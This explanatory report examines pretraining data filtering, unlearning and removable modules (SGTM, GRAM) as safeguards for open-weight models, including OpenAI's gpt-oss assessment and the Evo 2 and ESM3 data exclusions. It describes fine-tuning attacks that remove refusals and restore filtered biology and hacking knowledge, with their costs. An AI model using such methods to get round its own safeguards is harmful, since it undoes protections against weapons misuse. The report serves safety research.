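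Results for language models are less encouraging. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the fine-tuning needed to undo document filtering fell from 130,000 tokens at 113 million parameters to 100,000 at about a billion. The compute needed still rose, because each token takes more compute in a larger model, but only about sevenfold for a ninefold increase in size. Rathi and Radford likewise found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining.

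Those token counts are far smaller than the 300 million in Deep Ignorance. The attacks had different goals, which probably explains some of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi stopped once a model predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did, which is likely easier than answering exam questions as well as the unfiltered model. They also tuned each attack to succeed with as few tokens as possible. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks would probably work better on their models than the ones they ran.

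Filtering's advantage over unlearning was also smaller. Rathi and Radford needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to undo document filtering as to undo RMU at 1.8 billion parameters. Developers therefore now have good evidence that filtering lasts longer than unlearning, but they can't count on the tenfold improvement reported in Deep Ignorance.

More precise filtering may do better. Rathi and Radford also removed individual medical words and phrases while keeping the rest of each document. For the same loss of medical knowledge, this damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did. Undoing the strongest version of this filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones, while the model filtered by word and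 phrase mostly refused only the medical ones.

Glarou and Jaggi added active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 steps of normal pretraining, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. In a billion-parameter model, undoing the combined method took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. The model's general predictions were barely worse, but the extra protection again weakened related scientific knowledge somewhat: loss on biology questions was 0.59 higher than an unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 higher for filtering alone.

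## gpt-oss: a major release that filtered its data

O'Brien and colleagues built their filtered models as an experiment, and few people would choose one for everyday work. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models that people did want to use, after filtering some weapons-related text out of their training data. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 117 billion parameters, about 5 billion of them active for each token, and the smaller has 21 billion. The larger runs on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, and the smaller needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory.

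The gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, chief executive Sam Altman announced the project in March 2025, and the company postponed it indefinitely in July over security concerns.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the filter

OpenAI describes the filter in two sentences of the model card. It first says that it removed harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model. It then says that it removed "certain harmful data" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) subjects.

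OpenAI doesn't say how many documents the filter removed, whether it uses keywords or a classifier, or how much harmless scientific text it removed along with the hazardous text. It also doesn't report whether the filtering reduced the models' knowledge. The copy of the model card on OpenAI's site in June 2026 had the same description of the filter.

OpenAI also cut several biology datasets to about half their usual share of the pretraining data, according to its separate paper on worst-case risks. Unlike the filter, this reduction keeps much of the material on every topic.

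### A deliberately dangerous version

OpenAI's researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model, then judged whether that level of danger was acceptable. OpenAI based its case for release on this assessment rather than on the filter.

Other developers had mostly tested how often their open models refused harmful requests. OpenAI instead asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

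OpenAI assumed a strong attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the ability to build an equivalent model from scratch. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours, or about $10.5 million at $5 per GPU-hour, so this attacker could spend at least about a tenth as much on modifying it. Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR for attackers with far less computing power. Adding TAR to gpt-oss would therefore have done little to strengthen OpenAI's argument, even if it worked as well as its developers hoped.

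OpenAI first fine-tuned the model by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. It then trained one version further on biology, giving it a web browser, and another on hacking competitions.

OpenAI also asked three outside reviewers to check its methods: the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as most urgent. For example, it added a laboratory troubleshooting test based on protocols that a model couldn't have found online.

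### How dangerous it became

The table shows the results of OpenAI's own biology tests. The open models are DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The closed model is o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The expert scores are for comparison, and OpenAI's definition of them varies between tests.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
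|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about stages of making a biological weapon | About 20% | Above | Below | Within noise of all three |
| Multiple choice on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | Below | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

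These results come from a near-final version of gpt-oss. In the model card, which reports results for the released version, o3 leads on the know-how test as well.

In four further tests that SecureBio ran, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. However, SecureBio found it less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall.

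OpenAI says the fine-tuned model improved in biology mostly because it no longer refused requests and used a browser. The released model scored zero on the long written answers because it refused to give them. This suggests that much of what the fine-tuned model could do was already in the weights or on the web.

The researchers didn't fine-tune the other open models or give them the same tools, so the comparison underestimates what an attacker could get out of them and makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. When the researchers tested the released gpt-oss without browsing, at least one other open model matched or nearly matched it on most tests.

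Cybersecurity training achieved much less. The fine-tuned model scored three points below o3 on professional-level hacking challenges, and it couldn't complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Its mistakes mostly came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and stopping too early, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge, so removing cybersecurity knowledge might not have made much difference.

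### From the results to the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High level in either area. The researchers found that the release might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models but would not significantly advance it. They say these findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

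The margin below High may have been small. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had begun treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored close to o3 on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI also acknowledges that its attack may have fallen short of the worst case. The training dataset was fairly small, the tools were basic, and nobody tried to train the model on the documents the filter had removed.

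Even so, few developers go this far. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger thezvi writes that developers have usually ignored malicious fine-tuning, and that Meta and DeepSeek don't visibly consider it before releasing a model.

### Whether the filter worked

Filtering worked for O'Brien and colleagues but, as Casper and colleagues read OpenAI's paper, not for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues therefore suspect that its success depends on how it is implemented. They may well be right, but the evidence from gpt-oss is limited.

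OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology tests because OpenAI hadn't halved the biology data for o4-mini, as it had for gpt-oss. After they trained away o4-mini's refusals with the same data they had used for gpt-oss, the two models scored about the same. The researchers concluded that reducing the biology data had no substantial effect, and wrote that "pre-training filtering did not lead to easy wins".

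That wording combines the filter and the halving, but the comparison as described tests only the halving. OpenAI doesn't say whether o4-mini's data went through the CBRN filter, though it may have, since the filter dates from GPT-4o, an earlier model. If both models had the filter, comparing them can't show whether it works.

It isn't surprising that halving the data did so little. Suppose it meant dropping each biology document with a probability of one half, independently of the others. A fact that appears in $n$ documents would then disappear completely with probability

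$$P(\text{lost}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

For a fact that appears in ten documents, the chance that filtering removes all ten is about one in a thousand. The fact would nearly always remain in the training data, but in fewer documents, so the model might learn it less well. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on the hazardous topics, which is a much harder goal.

The two studies differ in several other ways.

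| | gpt-oss | Deep Ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | From GPT-4o, method and amount removed undisclosed | Published keyword list and classifier |
| Other changes to biology data | Several datasets halved | None in the main filtered models |
| Model size | 117 billion parameters, 5 billion active | 6.9 billion |
| Training text | Trillions of tokens | 550 billion tokens |
| Compared with | o4-mini, a different model | The same model trained on unfiltered text |
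| Biology tests | Mainly troubleshooting and unwritten know-how | Mainly multiple-choice knowledge questions |
| Tools | Web browser in the main tests | None, though one test supplied a relevant text |

The choice of comparison model matters most. gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in size, design and training as well as in their biology data, so o4-mini could have been weak in biology for an unrelated reason, which would have hidden the effect of filtering gpt-oss's data.

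Tests that allow browsing may also show little difference between filtered and unfiltered models, even if the filter has removed a lot of knowledge, because a filtered model can still answer from text it finds online.

OpenAI's filter may still have been weak. Without browsing, gpt-oss scored about the same as the best open models on most of the biology tests, where a serious gap in its knowledge might have lowered its scores. It also seems to have less general factual knowledge than o4-mini. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reports 16.8% accuracy for gpt-oss-120b and 23.4% for o4-mini. If gpt-oss had a further gap in biology, it is a little odd that it did about as well as o4-mini on the biology tests. But tests of laboratory troubleshooting depend partly on reasoning, at which gpt-oss is strong, so this is only weak evidence.

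Halving the biology data appears to have achieved little, while the effect of the CBRN filter remains unknown. OpenAI could measure it by training two small models, one with the filter and one without. The researchers suggest that attackers might not gain much quickly from training gpt-oss on more biology, since the missing half seemed not to matter. But in their list of limitations, they say that putting the filtered documents back, which OpenAI didn't try, could improve the model further. If it did, that would mean the filter had kept something useful from attackers, and the effort needed to replace it would show how durable the safeguard is.

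### The argument from marginal risk

OpenAI's second question, whether gpt-oss would advance the capability of open models, is about marginal risk, or how much more harm the release makes possible given what people can already download. The question is worth asking because if OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, anyone who wanted help with biology could still have used Kimi K2 or Qwen3, and everyone with a legitimate use for gpt-oss would have gone without it.

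The outside reviewers objected to how OpenAI measured this, because an attacker could ask a closed model for everything it is willing to answer and turn to an open model for the rest. They recommended estimating how well open models could fill the gaps left by closed models' refusals, and marked this as highly urgent. OpenAI declined, replying that closed models rarely refuse the harmless substitute tasks in most of its tests, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious tasks. That description of the tests is fair, but it also means they can't measure one of the main ways an open model could add to the danger.

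The standard also gets looser as other companies release models. SecureBio's analysis used DeepSeek R1-0528 as the best available open model, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat it. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out while OpenAI was still working, and OpenAI added them to its own comparison. They were good enough at biology for OpenAI to conclude that gpt-oss didn't significantly advance the state of the art, even though gpt-oss itself had not become safer.

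Small gains like this can add up to a large change. If five developers in turn each released a model four points better than the last, the best open model would gain 20 points, and each developer could say that its own contribution was small. OpenAI's own researchers warn that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could otherwise push open models to High or beyond without any obvious jump.

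OpenAI's first question addresses this problem by setting a limit that doesn't depend on what competitors release. A model that reached High after fine-tuning would fail that test even if many similar models were available. This solves the problem for OpenAI as long as it keeps the threshold fixed and its tests can detect when a model crosses it. The problem remains for developers that use only the marginal comparison.

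Marginal-risk reasoning also weakens the case for safeguards, since an attacker can switch to an equally capable model that has none. A developer that follows this logic has little reason to make its safeguards durable unless its model is clearly more capable than other open models.

### The case against the four explanations

OpenAI could afford to filter. It already had a filter, and even ten times the GPU-hours that O'Brien and colleagues used for filtering would be 1.4% of the GPU-hours OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. Other companies that have built filters for closed models could also reuse them, but a company without a filter would have to pay to develop one.

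The release is less informative about whether filtering damages useful capabilities. OpenAI focused the training data on science, technology and coding, and promotes gpt-oss for health applications, where the larger model nearly matches o3. The filter therefore left enough medical knowledge for the model to perform well there. But a filter that removed very little would have done the same, so other developers can't infer that a stricter one would be equally harmless.

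Immature methods look like the better explanation for why gpt-oss lacks tamper-resistant training. OpenAI's researchers expect that even small open models may eventually reach High, and write that continuing to release models safely will then probably require new approaches, citing TAR as one example. They evidently regard it as a research direction rather than something they could have used in gpt-oss.

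The evidence on incentives is mixed. OpenAI postponed a release that it had publicly promised, invited criticism and published a study of how its own model could become more dangerous, which suggests that it was not indifferent to the risks. But a company that earns its money from closed models can probably delay an open one more easily than a company whose reputation depends on open releases. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the open models to reporters as "complementary to the other products that we release" (Fortune, 2025).

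OpenAI had much less reason to make the filter strong or to measure its strength. It decided whether to release the model by asking two questions about what the model could do after fine-tuning, and the answers were reassuring even without evidence that the filter had helped.

### OpenAI's later open weights

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models fine-tuned from the two gpt-oss models to classify content according to a policy the user supplies. OpenAI trained them without additional biological or cybersecurity data, so it decided that the worst-case results for gpt-oss applied to them too. Since the company started from existing models, it had no new pretraining data to filter.

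That argument would not cover a model that OpenAI pretrained from scratch. OpenAI would have to choose a filter for that model and repeat the worst-case test. None of the products that OpenAI announced between 22 September and 4 November 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, is an open-weight model.

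## Anthropic's filtering and removable-module experiments

OpenAI did not report how gpt-oss would have performed without its weapons filter. Anthropic has made that comparison for its own filter, using research models. Claude is a closed model, but the findings on removing knowledge also apply to open models. People at Anthropic, or working with it, have since published two other methods that store hazardous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can delete. One training run could then produce a full model for vetted customers and a reduced one for anyone to download.

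### What a 33% reduction means

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of finding text about CBRN weapons in a pretraining corpus. The method that used the least compute searched for names from a list, and one of those that used the most gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet written rules on what to flag. They had no labelled documents for testing these classifiers, so they had Claude write some. Claude produced the harmless documents by answering harmless science questions, and a version that doesn't refuse requests produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP.

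Claude with written rules did best on these documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines how much hazardous text a classifier catches with how often its flags are right, and a perfect score is 1. Running Claude over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used a much smaller model as their filter, fine-tuned for the task, which scored 0.94.

They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the other on the same number of filtered documents. At the filter setting they chose, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they measure it against guessing, which scores 25%:

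$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}=\frac{2.9}{8.7}\approx 33\%$$

Suppose the test has 1,000 questions. Someone who guesses gets about 250 right, the unfiltered model gets 337 and the filtered one 308. The difference of 29 is about 9% of the unfiltered model's correct answers, but a third of the 87 it got beyond guessing. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points, or 4 questions, so that one-third reduction could plausibly be between a quarter and two-fifths.

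Filtering therefore left two-thirds of the margin over guessing, and the margin was small to begin with. If the same filter removed a third of the margin from a model that scored 70%, that model would still score 55%. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since Rathi and Radford found that filtering works better in larger models.

Chen and colleagues found that the filter caused no significant loss of performance on prose, code, general knowledge, or the chemistry and biology questions closest to the removed material. The maths results were noisy. When they made the filter stricter, performance on harmless chemistry and biology fell most.

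When Chen and colleagues added the Claude classifier as a second stage, the resulting model scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote. So a developer can't rely on a classifier's test score and may have to train several models to find out whether a filter works.

Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning attacks to future work, so their results don't show how long the reduction would last in an open model. O'Brien and colleagues tested their own filter against such attacks in Deep Ignorance.

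### Text that the filter misses

Filters miss some hazardous documents, so models still learn from them. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the harm from those documents. Shilov did the work on a research fellowship run by Anthropic. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), refines an earlier technique called gradient routing. The developer trains the model on the hazardous text but confines what it learns from that text to a small set of reserved weights, then sets those weights to zero.

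Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a larger block of units called an MLP, which processes each token separately. In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in every layer. Training then depends on how confidently a classifier has labelled the text:

- **Labelled hazardous.** The model uses all its weights to predict the text, but only the reserved weights change.
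- **Labelled harmless.** The reserved weights are switched off, so the other weights learn to work without them.
- **Unlabelled.** Training proceeds as normal, and any weight can change.

In the usual notation, the weights are $\theta=\{\theta_{\text{forget}},\theta_{\text{retain}}\}$, where $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ are the reserved ones. For each batch, training calculates a gradient $\nabla_\theta$, which gives the direction in which to change every weight. On text labelled hazardous, SGTM replaces the part for the ordinary weights with zero:

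$$\{\nabla_{\theta_{\text{forget}}},\ \nabla_{\theta_{\text{retain}}}\}\;\longrightarrow\;\{\nabla_{\theta_{\text{forget}}},\ 0\}$$

The method tolerates labelling errors because deleting the reserved weights also removes much of what the model learned from hazardous documents the classifier missed. Early in training, the labelled examples cause the reserved weights to specialise in the topic. The model then relies on those weights to predict unlabelled documents on the same topic, so most of the learning from those documents happens there too. With filtering, training on a missed document changes weights throughout the model.

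Shilov and colleagues measured this with a model of 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. They call the ratio of the two numbers leakage:

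$$\text{leakage}=\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.007$$

For a filter, leakage is 1 by definition. SGTM's leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. However, these models are all tiny by current standards, and Spanish is far easier to tell from English than dangerous biology is from harmless biology.

In a second, more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using Wikipedia's automatic topic labels. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which drops biology articles, and a strict one, which also drops medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows each method's penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would need to do equally well. A developer wants a high figure in the first row and low figures in the others.

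| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography and history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

(The negative figures mean that filtered models did better than the ordinary one, because they spent the freed compute on other articles.)

SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter did. But the weak filter removed nearly as much biology with much less loss in medicine and chemistry, and many developers would probably choose it given these results. Shilov and colleagues argue that large models learn a lot from few examples, so documents that slip past a filter would undermine it more in frontier models than in their experiment. That may well be right, but their models were too small to show it.

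SGTM resisted a fine-tuning attack for about as long as filtering did. When half the fine-tuning data was biology, an RMU model returned to the ordinary model's level in 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models both took 350, or 92 million tokens of biology. That is about two-thirds of the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the whole training corpus.

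The developer gets a reduced model by deleting the reserved weights and should get a full one by keeping them. With the default settings, however, the full model was so poor at biology that an ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less compute, probably because so few weights had been free to learn the subject. Looser settings cut that penalty to 30%, but the penalty after deletion also fell, to 88%, somewhat below the penalty from filtering. A company hoping to sell the full model to biologists would want a penalty smaller than 30%.

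### Sixteen versions from one run

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for producing several useful versions at once. Most of them work at the software company AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic. In their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), the developer adds new units to the MLP in every layer instead of reserving existing ones, and each hazardous subject gets its own module. A layer's output is then

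$$h_{\text{out}}=E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_{i=1}^{4} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_{\text{core}}$ is the general-purpose part, $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules there are $2^4=16$ combinations.

Training on a virology paper uses the core and the virology module, and always updates the module. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the core's general-purpose weights as frozen during this training. In the main experiment they were frozen only half the time, because letting the core learn a little from each subject improved the full model, though it weakened the separation between core and modules. Training on general text always updates the core, and sometimes includes a randomly chosen module so that the core works whichever modules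 are on.

In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data, one with none of the four subjects and four with one subject each.

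Roland and colleagues score models by compute ratio, which is the share of an ordinary model's training run needed to predict the text equally well. A score of 1 matches the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 matches it halfway through training. The table shows their averages over the five versions. LoRA adapters are small add-ons, which they trained on top of a filtered model. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes the model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible.

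| Method | General text | Subject kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five filtered models | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtered model with LoRA adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM did nearly as well as five separate training runs. A GRAM model still scored about 0.5 on a removed subject, but so did a filtered model that had never seen the subject, because much of predicting a virology paper is predicting ordinary scientific English.

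GRAM's clearest advantage came when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues trained smaller models with half the labels removed at random, and GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects while filtering scored 0.85. After fine-tuning, the scores were 0.76 and 0.85. Real labelling errors are unlikely to be random, though. A classifier tends to miss the same kind of document repeatedly, perhaps everything in one language, and a module might then have no labelled examples to start specialising from.

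### What a second version costs

If one training run costs $C$, filtering the data differently for each of $N$ versions costs $N \times C$. A developer using GRAM pays for one run, plus whatever extra training makes up for the small loss in general ability. If $r$ is the compute ratio on general text, the total is roughly

$$\frac{C}{r}$$

Training a second, separately filtered version of OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model would have cost about $10.5 million more in computing. At GRAM's ratio of 0.96, making up the loss would have cost about $440,000. With all four modules on, the ratio was 0.90, and the cost rises to about $1.2 million. These estimates assume that results from an 800-million-parameter model hold for a 117-billion-parameter one, and they leave out the engineers' time.

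A company that filters virology out of its only model can't sell that knowledge to a vaccine laboratory. With GRAM, it could serve the full model to laboratories it has vetted and delete the virology module from the files it publishes. Roland and colleagues suggest this use for open releases, but only in one sentence. The company has to delete the module rather than switch it off, because anyone who downloads the files could switch it back on.

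A developer that wants a public model and a private one, differing only in virology, may not need GRAM. It could filter its data, publish the resulting model, and train a private LoRA adapter that restores the missing subject. In the main experiment, this worked about as well as GRAM. GRAM was better at combining subjects, which this developer would have little need to do. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four LoRA adapters together, virology performance fell to 0.78, while GRAM's stayed at 0.95. They also caution that adapters may be too small to absorb a subject with much more than 40 million tokens of text.

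Both approaches create a new file to protect. The private module or adapter would fit the public model, so anyone with a leaked copy could restore the missing subject without any training. Each module in the main experiment had only 49 million parameters, a small fraction of the whole model. A company that only publishes weights would also have to start hosting the full version and vetting its users, or it would gain nothing from training it.

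### How hard the removed knowledge is to restore

GRAM resists relearning much better than unlearning does. After fine-tuning on the removed subjects, the score on those subjects rose from 0.46 to 0.91 with MaxEnt, an unlearning method, but only from 0.54 to 0.63 with GRAM. MaxEnt had mostly hidden the knowledge, as RMU does.

The attack was small, however. Roland and colleagues gave the attacker about half a million tokens per subject, 1.3% of what the model had originally seen, and allowed up to 200 passes over them. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens in their attacks on filtered models. Roland and colleagues say they modelled a limited adversary and that more data or compute should recover more, even from filtered models.

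They also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. The average score on the removed subjects fell from 0.70 in the smallest GRAM model to 0.42 in the largest, and the score after fine-tuning fell from 1.09 to 0.45.

Anthropic concludes that getting around the protection became relatively harder and more expensive as models got larger. The fine-tuning results support this less strongly than they appear to, because the attacker's data stayed fixed at half a million tokens while the developer's training data grew. The attacker had about 20% as much text on a subject as the developer at the smallest model size, and about 0.2% as much at the largest. With so much less data, an attacker would probably recover less whatever the method. Measuring the cost of a full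 recovery at each size would test the claim better.

Each score is also relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A large model with virology removed might therefore be more useful for virology than a small model with nothing removed.

### Why hacking is harder to separate than virology

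Scores for individual subjects varied widely around the averages. With only the virology module on, the GRAM model scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. Removing the cybersecurity module therefore left the model about as good at predicting security papers as an ordinary model three-quarters of the way through training.

The score for removed virology can be estimated from the overall average, which weights the four subjects equally. If a subject's score hardly depends on which other modules are on, the four scores should add up to $4\times0.543\approx2.17$. Subtracting the three known scores leaves about 0.69 for virology, somewhat below cybersecurity. The same calculation for the LoRA adapters gives 0.63 for virology and 0.72 for cybersecurity. By these rough estimates, both methods removed virology slightly more completely than cybersecurity.

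A subject separates less well when the model can learn more of it from other data. Lisp separated almost completely because it looks unlike other programming languages and Roland and colleagues had kept it out of the general code. The model could learn much more about cybersecurity from the general data, which contained 2.4 billion tokens of code, 60 times as many tokens as the cybersecurity papers. A model that has learned how programs, networks and operating systems work can predict much of a paper about attacking them.

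The same overlap exists in practice. To fix a program that writes past the end of its allotted memory, a programmer has to understand what triggers the error, and so does an attacker who wants to exploit it. Removing that knowledge from a model would make it worse at repairing code. Virology overlaps less with general biology. A student can learn how cells copy DNA without learning what makes one strain of a virus spread more easily than another. Those details are mostly in specialist papers, which a developer can filter out of the training data or send to a removable module.

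This is only a difference of degree. When Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge, the model also got worse at medicine and chemistry, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that virology may be too close to general biology for any method to separate them cleanly.

The cybersecurity results also measure only how well the model predicts the wording of research papers on security, networks and operating systems, rather than working attacks. One example sentence from Roland and colleagues is about tricking an AI model into misclassifying its inputs. A model that predicts such papers badly might still be good at breaking into computers, especially if it writes code well. A virology module is therefore much more realistic than a hacking module for a developer whose customers mainly want a coding assistant.

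### Obstacles to using GRAM in a released model

In July 2026 Anthropic said that GRAM had not been used in any production model and that "we're not sure it ever will be". The statement was still on its website on 6 October 2026.

Roland and colleagues expect that building GRAM into a production system would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. They also haven't tested post-training, which almost every chat model goes through and which could strengthen or weaken the separation. Another difficulty is that many large open models, including gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 flagship, use only some of their parameters for each token, and there are no published results for SGTM or GRAM on models of that kind.

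The tests of both methods measured how well models predict text, which is a reasonable guide to ability but doesn't show whether a model could still help someone with a dangerous task. Shilov and colleagues chose this measure because their models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. Alex Cloud and Cem Anil worked on both SGTM and GRAM, so the second study isn't a fully independent check on the first. A company deciding what to include in its next open model would have good reason to treat GRAM as unproven, even though filtering, the simpler method it imitates, has much more evidence behind it.

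### Models that can work out what is missing

When Roland and colleagues presented GRAM on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether it would still be useful once models can keep learning after release and work out missing knowledge. The objection applies equally to filtering, because a model that wasn't trained on a fact might still derive it from general science or reconstruct it by reading enough papers.

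One reply gives two arguments in defence of removal. First, a developer could monitor what people feed into the model and step in before it produces dangerous instructions. Second, a model that has to read millions of tokens of virology first needs more computing than one that already knows the subject. The reply makes the first argument only for closed models, since a developer can't monitor a model running on someone else's computer. An open model would have to rely on the second, which weakens as computing gets cheaper and models become able to handle longer documents.

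How serious this is probably depends on the subject. A model that writes good code can rediscover a lot of hacking by testing attacks on a test computer and trying again within seconds. Reasoning alone is less useful in virology, where many of the important facts came from experiments that a model without access to the results would need a laboratory to repeat. Removal should therefore last longest for biological facts that are hard to derive and hard to find.

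## Evo 2 and ESM3: data exclusion in open biology models

Developers of general language models have mostly tested knowledge removal on research models, but two prominent open biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3, were released with hazardous data excluded from their training. A genome language model learns to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a chat model learns to predict the next word. A protein language model learns to predict amino acids, the units that make up a protein, usually by filling in ones hidden during training. Scientists use both to predict the effects of mutations and to design new sequences.

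### What the developers left out

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, built the genome model Evo 2 with NVIDIA, Stanford and others, and released it in February 2025. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) but kept those that infect bacteria. They wanted to avoid giving everyone who downloaded the model the ability to manipulate and design viruses that cause disease in people.

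Evo 2's developers had made the same exclusion for Evo 1, where it had little effect. Evo 1 was trained only on bacteria and their viruses, according to NVIDIA's comparison of the two models. Evo 2 was meant to cover all of life, so the exclusion left a significant gap in its coverage.

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale, which published the weights of the smallest, the 1.4-billion-parameter ESM3-open. To filter the training data, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, made two lists. One held about 4 million protein sequences found almost exclusively in viruses. The other held 187,000 sequences from organisms on the US government's Select Agents and Toxins List, which covers dangerous pathogens and poisons. They then removed every training sequence that closely matched anything on either list.

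The filter removed 10.6 million sequences. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* puts the training data at 2.78 billion natural proteins, so this was roughly 0.4%, compared with over 8% of documents in Deep Ignorance. Hayes and colleagues also deleted 9,462 of the 68,103 keywords that describe what a protein does, so that users couldn't prompt the model with terms for viruses and toxins. They describe these steps as a precaution. The outside scientists who reviewed the filtered model all agreed that the benefits of releasing it greatly outweighed the risks.

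### What the models lost

Hayes and colleagues also trained a version of ESM3-open on unfiltered data with the same amount of computing, so the two models can be compared directly. The first two rows of the table show how well each model's predictions about mutations agreed with laboratory measurements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The third row gives scores from 0 to 1 for the predicted protein shapes.

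| Test | Unfiltered | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations, viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations, other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Shapes of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

ESM3-open did no better on viral mutations than a standard table of how often one amino acid replaces another, which contains nothing about any particular virus. It lost almost nothing on other proteins. It could also still predict the shapes of viral proteins nearly as well as before, probably because the rules of protein folding are much the same everywhere, so the model could learn them from other proteins. Excluding an organism's data therefore removes only some of a model's abilities related to that organism.

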